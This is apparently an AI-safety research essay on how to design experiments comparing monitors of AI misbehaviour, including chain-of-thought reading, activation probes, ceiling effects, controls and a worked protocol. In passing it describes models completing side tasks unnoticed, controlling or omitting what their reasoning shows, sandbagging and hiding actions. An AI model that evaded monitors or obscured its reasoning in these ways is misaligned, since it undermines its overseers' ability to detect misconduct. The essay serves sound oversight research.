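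People who would keep the extra method point out that monitors will face harder cases than today's tests contain. METR found that target models complete more side tasks unnoticed as their capability rises relative to the monitor's. Action-only evidence can also weaken without warning, as it did when the smaller looped model's final answers became shorter. After such a change, a previously redundant method may be the only one that works.

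On its own, this argument would justify keeping every method forever. It needs some evidence that the method would help on harder cases, such as a gain on the hardest part of the current test. The extra method may also fail when the baseline does. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that Astra can control the contents of its chain of thought much better than its predecessors could. The models whose actions are hardest to judge may therefore also be the ones whose reasoning is least reliable. Probes can be unreliable too, since one that works almost perfectly on one dataset can do no better than chance on another.

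Whether a tie is enough evidence for a decision depends largely on whether the decision can be reversed. A company that switches off a redundant probe can switch it on again later if it has kept the probe and can still read the model's activations. It can also keep running the probe on a small sample of traffic to check whether the two methods still perform equally well. A tie on cases that resemble real use is therefore a fairly good reason to switch the probe off. A readable chain of thought is much harder to recover once a developer has trained its models in ways that degrade it or moved their reasoning out of text, and a tie on a test where both methods score near the maximum is far too little evidence for giving it up.

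## Which experimental designs leave room for a difference?

Testing for a ceiling before building the new method wastes the least effort. If the strongest available reader, using the baseline method, catches 39 of 40 sample cases of misbehaviour, no new method can show much improvement on cases of that kind.

### A pilot with the strong reader alone

A pilot should use the same reader, measure and false-positive rate as the main experiment. The contest described in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) shows why the measure matters. The organisers had the datasets made in advance, so they could have checked the baselines' headroom before the contest. For three weeks they ranked teams by balanced accuracy, and the baseline text judge's score on the Iris dataset left clear room for improvement. They then switched to AUROC, and EleutherAI later complained that by this measure the baseline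 had practically solved Iris before anyone entered.

The pilot has to test the reader as a monitor, because the reader's ability to solve the target model's problems is a poor predictor of how well it monitors. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Phi-3-Mini solved 21% of the problems in one mathematics set and 27% of the science questions in GPQA. Its balanced accuracy at detecting natural errors in other models' solutions was 0.79 on the mathematics set but only 0.54 on GPQA, close to guessing.

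Forty misbehaving cases are enough to tell roughly whether a monitor is at ceiling. If it catches 24 of them, its true recall is probably between 43% and 75%, clearly below the ceiling. Someone should also read the 16 misses, because if some are mislabeled, the monitor has less room to improve than its score suggests.

The main drawback of piloting is that the team shouldn't use the pilot cases again. Suppose it tries five collections and keeps the one on which the baseline did worst. Some of that poor result will be bad luck. If the same cases and verdicts count in the main experiment, that bad luck will lower the baseline's score but not the new method's, biasing the comparison in favor of the new method.

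### Grading the cases by difficulty

A single average can hide a gain that occurs only on hard cases, so it helps to grade cases by difficulty and report results for each grade. Researchers should assign the grades before they see the new method's results. They can base the grades on how they built each case, how long an expert needs to judge it, or the score of a reader that has no other part in the experiment.

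*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can mislead. Three leading models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. The researchers labelled 130 solutions as sound, 83 as having a wrong answer, and 24 as having the right answer but an error in the reasoning. Eight readers judged whether each solution contained an error, once without the correct answer and once with it. The errors were unintentional, but finding them is similar to a monitor's job.

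Seeing the correct answer raised the readers' average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Recall rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 flawed solutions with a right answer, recall fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. The readers got better at noticing that two answers differed, but there was no evidence that they got better at checking reasoning. A rule that flags every solution with a wrong answer and nothing else would score 0.888, higher than any of the eight readers scored without seeing the correct answer.

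The interval is wide because grading left only 24 cases in the most interesting grade. The researchers also had to settle 16 of those labels themselves after the two review processes.

Cases can also differ in how much the new method has to work with. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, define four levels for tests of the chain of thought:

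- At level 0, the target model may not need its chain of thought at all.
- At level 1, it needs the chain of thought to reach its answer.
- At level 2, it also needs the chain of thought to process the particular thing the monitor is looking for.
- At level 3, it has to devote a long unbroken stretch of computation mainly to that thing.

One evaluation includes only cases that meet numerical conditions. One of its tasks is to judge whether a patient's details influenced a diagnosis. A detail counts only if including it raises the rate of the target answer by more than 8 percentage points. For level 1, the model must also give that answer less than 1% of the time without a chain of thought. These conditions rule out easy tasks and tasks with only a few possible answers.

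On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Sorting cases only by whether they need a chain of thought would therefore have put these failures in the group where monitoring is supposed to work. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable at level 3 if the stretch of computation is long enough, but they did not test that level.

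### Innocent cases that resemble misbehaviour

If every innocent transcript is obviously innocent, two monitors may both have false positive rates near zero, and the test can't show which would raise fewer false alarms in use. In a harder innocent case, an agent might delete a folder because the user asked it to, or install an unusual package that the task needs.

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) shows the effect of such cases in a neighbouring field. It tests programs that decide whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. One program wrongly matched 0.0% of randomly chosen unrelated pairs, but 4.6% of unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. In practice, such a program mostly compares names that already look alike, so a test with random pairs would have made it look better than it is.

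Harder innocent cases also leave more room for recall to improve. In the equal-spread model, a method that raises d′ from 3.5 to 4.0 adds only 2.3 points of recall at a 5% FPR. If the team replaces the innocent cases with ones that score one standard deviation higher, the same method raises d′ from 2.5 to 3.0 and recall from 80.4% to 91.2%. The misbehaving cases haven't changed, but the threshold is higher, so more of those cases score close to it.

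*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares monitors on runs with and without a nudge towards some behaviour. A monitor can do well on innocent runs overall by passing the easy ones without a nudge, while wrongly flagging many where the nudge was present but had no effect. In one setting, making the nudge explicit raised recall by 11 points but g-mean² by only 0.01, because the monitors also flagged more innocent runs. Innocent runs with a nudge can be scarce. In another setting, an explicit nudge worked about 99% of the time, so it failed in only 15 runs.

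A monitor's FPR on a test with many look-alikes is not the FPR to expect in use. Suppose a monitor flags 30% of look-alikes and 0.1% of ordinary innocent runs. If half the innocent runs in the test are look-alikes, the monitor's FPR on the test is about 15%. If only 1% of innocent runs in practice are look-alikes, its FPR there is about 0.4%. Reporting separate FPRs for look-alikes and ordinary innocent runs lets readers calculate the rate for their own mix.

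### Crossing weak and strong readers with every method

An experiment with one reader can't show whether a gain depends on that reader. In a crossed design, several readers each use every method on the same cases. This needs more computation but no new labels, which are often the main expense.

The eight readers in the physics study ranged from near guessing to quite good. Without the correct answer, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528 and Fable 5 had 0.844. With it, Qwen3-32B caught 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 caught 98.8%. A test that used only these solutions and always supplied the correct answer would have made the two readers look almost equally good.

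The weakest readers may be of little use in a crossed design. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, three small monitors averaged balanced accuracies of 0.52 to 0.56 on GPQA. When readers do little better than guessing, a method can appear useless because they can't use the evidence it supplies.

Suppose a new method raises a weak reader's recall from 55% to 75% and a strong reader's from 95% to 97%. A team that plans to deploy the strong reader now knows the method will add little on cases like these, but not whether it would help on harder ones. To find out, the team can look for a difficulty grade at which the strong reader's recall is also about 55% with the baseline method. If the new method then raises recall to around 75%, the high starting score had hidden the benefit. If recall barely changes, the method probably supplied something that only the weak reader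 lacked.

The result for the weak reader is still useful to someone who might deploy that reader to save money. The weak reader catches 75% of the misbehaviour with the method, while the strong reader catches 95% without the method.

A method can also hurt strong readers more than weak ones. Yeadon and colleagues gave readers solutions with wrong answers and told them that these answers were known to be correct. Fable 5 flagged 19% of these solutions, down from 83% when it saw no reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%. Both ended below the unaided rate of every other reader in the comparison, the lowest of which was 37%. A team that tested only weak readers could have badly underestimated the damage from a wrong reference answer. Wrong reference answers do occur. The researchers found 16 unphysical or incorrect ones among the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

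### Limiting what the reader sees

If no harder cases are available, researchers can make the reader's job harder by giving it less text or less time to reason. Khan and colleagues did this when they withheld the story from the judges in their debates. Such a limit restricts how much the reader's own abilities can help it, and can create a lot of headroom with almost no extra work.

The drawback of limiting a strong reader is that nobody will deploy it in that form. A method that summarises a long transcript may help greatly when the reader can see only 2,000 words, but add nothing when it can read the whole record. The limit is easiest to justify when the deployed monitor would face it too, for example because it has to approve each action within a second. Yeadon and colleagues set one reader, Kimi K3, to low thinking to save money, and they warn against treating its scores as a measure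 of what the model can do.

A limit can also have unintended effects. The same researchers showed readers one step of a solution at a time and counted the whole solution as flagged if they flagged any step. Under this rule, if a reader wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, a sound 12-step solution has about a 22% chance of being flagged. Longer solutions would get more false alarms even if the reader judged every step equally well.

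Both methods also need the same budget. If a new method calls the reader three times and the baseline calls it once, the team should also test the baseline with three calls. Otherwise a gain could come from the extra calls.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a case where the new method should win if the experiment works. For an activation-based monitor, it could be a signal that exists only in the activations, like the random vector that Oldfield and colleagues inserted. If the monitor misses it, a tie on the main test may mean only that the monitor doesn't work.

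*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a way to decide in advance where such a win is possible. Consider all the claims someone might want to check about a model. Let A_input be those that the transcript settles, and A_X those that a monitor reading some other evidence X can settle. This monitor can beat a transcript monitor only on

A_X \ A_input

which means the claims in A_X that are not in A_input. If a test contains no such claims, a tie is guaranteed for perfect readers, and there is little point in running it to find out whether X is useful.

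The same paper shows why a positive control should resemble the real task. It studies a method that translates activations into text. The translations could be matched perfectly to the activations they came from, but they barely helped to choose between contradictory accounts of those activations. A control that checked only whether the text carried information about the activations would have succeeded completely, but it would have been a poor guide to whether the method could tell an honest model from a dishonest one.

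A negative control is a case where the new method should not help. A gain there suggests that something else is responsible, such as a clue in the formatting or the reader's general knowledge. EleutherAI's 120 identical replies served as a negative control, because a text judge could beat chance on them only by using something other than the reply.

Being asked twice can also change a reader's verdict. In the physics study, some readers saw their earlier verdict together with the correct answer and could revise it. In a control condition, they could revise it without seeing the answer. Compared with the control, seeing the answer led readers to withdraw 41 percentage points more of their mistaken flags on sound solutions, but also 19 points more of their correct flags on flawed solutions that had the right answer.

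The strongest control in that study kept each solution fixed and changed only the reference answer. When a false reference agreed with a solution's wrong answer, the readers' flag rate was 66 points lower than with the true reference. In 177 cases, a reader with no reference answer had found the exact location of the first error. Given the false reference, the same reader passed the solution as sound in 98 of those cases. When the false reference instead contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags pointed to a step in the middle of the reasoning. Swapping the reference takes little extra work because it needs no new cases or labels.

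A similar negative control for a chain-of-thought experiment replaces the reasoning with an equally long, neutral description of the actions. If recall rises as much as it does with the real reasoning, the content of the reasoning wasn't responsible. Scores on any of these controls should stay out of the main average, since researchers designed the cases to be easy or impossible and can shift the average by adding more of them.

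### Choosing cases on which readers disagree

Most cases in a large collection may be useless for comparing two strong monitors because both get them right. However, keeping only the difficult cases can make two equally good monitors appear different.

Suppose two equally good methods each catch 90% of 1,000 misbehaving cases and make independent mistakes. The first misses 100 cases, and the second catches 90 of those. If the team keeps only the cases the first method missed, the first scores 0% and the second scores 90%. Keeping only the cases the second method missed would reverse the scores.

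Keeping all the cases on which the two methods disagree is fairer, since two equally good methods would each score 50%, but it greatly exaggerates real differences. If the true recalls are 90% and 92%, only the first method is right on about 72 cases, and only the second on about 92. On those 164 cases they score 44% and 56%, so a 2-point gap becomes a 12-point gap.

Running both methods again on the selected cases helps if the misses were due to chance. In the example, both would then score about 90%. But a reader that gives the same verdict every time will miss the same 100 cases, and the false gap will remain. A safer approach is to work out what kind of case the misses are and run both methods on new cases of that kind.

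Another approach is to use separate models to select hard cases. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) used two small language models. The researchers repeatedly trained both models on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest, then put the examples with the largest average errors into a hard test set. They made a normal test set from the remaining examples so users could compare scores on both. This approach creates headroom only if the methods under test tend to fail on the same cases as the selecting models. If their mistakes are unrelated, the methods will do as well on the selected cases as on the rest.

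Using a separate reader to select cases can still be unfair if it is closely related to one of the models being compared. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test sets by removing examples that a chosen model got right. When a compared model shared its original training with the filtering model, its rank never improved and could get worse. On two sets about whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest filter also left all the models scoring about 35% to 45%, close to a floor, where a few lucky answers could change the ranking. For monitors, this means that a Qwen model should not select the cases for a comparison between a Qwen reader and a Gemma reader.

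Researchers can also choose test questions without using the monitors' mistakes. Ashuach and colleagues kept only questions on which two target models differed, which left 142 to 216 of about 1,000 questions in one mathematics set, depending on the pair of models. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because the two models' labels there are opposites and a probe could have learned to reverse the other model's signal. Oldfield and colleagues similarly trained their monitors on the full set and then used disagreement under paraphrase only to choose test cases.

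### Broader tests and how long they last

EleutherAI responded to a ceiling effect by testing its detector on a wider range of data. Late in Aletheia's Quest, the detector scored so high on the validation sets that two versions could differ by only a few thousandths of AUROC but behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. The final test set was hidden, so the team built a battery of 28 datasets with 6,168 rows. The team drew examples from existing collections of lies, hallucinations and simulated insider trading, and made several new datasets. The battery covers secret keeping, sandbagging, false claims of ignorance and agents that hide what they did.

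The variety makes it harder for a method to do well on every dataset because of one lucky feature, but the datasets are small, averaging about 220 rows each. If half of those rows are lies, an AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about ±0.04. With 28 comparisons at the usual 5% level, we would also expect one or two false differences between equally good methods. The team tried around 290 versions of its detectors during the contest, so its best scores on any data it used for development are probably too high.

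The contest also shows that a team can misjudge where the ceiling is. EleutherAI thought its final activation-based entry, with an average AUROC of 0.945, was close to the limit, but a rival team reached about 0.97 on the last day.

Even a well-designed test may lose its headroom as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used tests of language models and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. They calculated an index from the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

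S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here SE is the standard error of the difference. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The formula doesn't account for how high the scores are, so five models tied at 40% would also make a test look saturated.

Tests curated by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age, though the comparison is uncertain because the crowdsourced tests were older on average. Hiding the test data made no clear difference, but only 8 of the 60 tests were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy has no effect. Hiding the data can prevent a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't make easy questions harder.

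Larger tests also appeared to take longer to saturate, but this is partly a result of the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test of n questions had only √n. If the best model scores 97% and the fifth best 95%, the index is 0.85 on a test of 1,000 questions and 0.59 on a test of 10,000, so the larger test counts as less saturated with the same scores. This difference is reasonable for an index of how well a test separates models, but it doesn't mean larger tests contain harder questions. The researchers recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test. For monitors, a team could retire a grade once its strongest baseline reader catches more than a set share of the cases.

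### A worked protocol

Suppose a team wants to know whether its strongest reader catches more misbehaviour when it sees the chain of thought as well as the actions. The smallest gain that would matter to the team is 10 percentage points of recall at a 5% false positive rate.

It starts with a pilot of three grades and picks the one on which the reader catches 16 to 28 of 40 misbehaving cases from the actions alone. If no grade fits, it makes harder or easier cases before going on. The full set of cases is:

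| Cases | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, misbehaving | 40 in each of three grades | Choose the main grade |
| Pilot, innocent | 200 | Set a rough threshold |
| Main grade, misbehaving | 400 | Decide the result |
| Other two grades, misbehaving | 100 each | Show how the gain varies with difficulty |
| Innocent, first set | 1,000, including 200 look-alikes | Set the final thresholds |
| Innocent, second set | 1,000, including 200 look-alikes | Measure the FPR |
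| Positive control | 50 misbehaving, 50 innocent | Check that the monitor can use the reasoning |

With 400 shared cases, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gain, even if the two monitors disagree on half of them. If many cases come from the same scenario, the team needs more cases and should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole scenarios, as Yeadon and colleagues did with their physics questions.

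The positive control consists of pairs of runs in which the agent takes the same actions. For example, an agent might choose the same supplier in both runs, once because of a secret instruction to favour that supplier, which its reasoning reveals, and once because the supplier is cheapest. A monitor that sees only the actions cannot tell the two runs apart.

The team tests each of three readers, from weak to strong, under three conditions: the actions alone, the actions with the reasoning, and the actions with a neutral description of the same length. This takes 24,300 verdicts, excluding the pilot. The team uses only the strongest reader's result on the main grade to decide the question.

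Before running the main test, the team writes down how it will interpret the result. Some scientific journals require this for registered reports, which they review before the results are known. BMC Biology's *Registered reports* asks authors to describe in advance any checks that the data must pass, and gives the absence of floor or ceiling effects as an example. Global Environmental Psychology's *Registered Reports* has the same rule and asks for at least 80% power. Yeadon and colleagues likewise fixed their three main comparisons before they swapped the reference answers. The team applies these rules in order:

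1. If the monitor with access to the reasoning catches fewer than 40 of the 50 misbehaving control cases, or flags more than 10 of the 50 innocent ones, the experiment is uninformative.
2. If either monitor's measured FPR is below 2.5% or above 7.5%, the experiment is uninformative.
3. If the 95% interval for the difference in recall excludes zero, the team reports a gain or a loss. It credits a gain to the reasoning only if the reasoning also beats the neutral description by the same test.
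4. If there is no clear difference and the action-only monitor caught more than 80% of the cases, the result is uninformative because of a possible ceiling. If both monitors caught fewer than 20%, it is uninformative because of a possible floor.
5. If the 90% interval lies entirely below 10 points, the team concludes that any gain on this grade is too small to matter.
6. In all other cases, the result is uninformative because there were too few data.

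The 80% limit in the fourth rule is a judgement call. Above 80%, a 10-point gain would require the monitor to use the reasoning to catch more than half of the cases it otherwise misses.

Suppose that all the checks succeed, and that of the 400 cases, the action-only monitor catches 248 and the monitor with the reasoning catches 256. The monitor with the reasoning catches 44 cases that the action-only monitor misses, and misses 36 that the action-only monitor catches. The difference is 2 points, with a 90% interval from −1.7 to 5.7. The fifth rule applies, and the team can say that the reasoning adds less than 10 points on cases of this difficulty.

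Now suppose that the pilot was misleading. The action-only monitor catches 380 cases and the monitor that also sees the reasoning catches 384, including 10 that the action-only monitor misses, while the action-only monitor catches 6 that the other misses. The difference is 1 point, and the interval is narrower, from about −0.6 to 2.6. The result is uninformative under the fourth rule because the action-only monitor caught 95% of the cases, so the narrower interval is not better evidence that the reasoning adds little. The team would have to repeat the test with harder cases.
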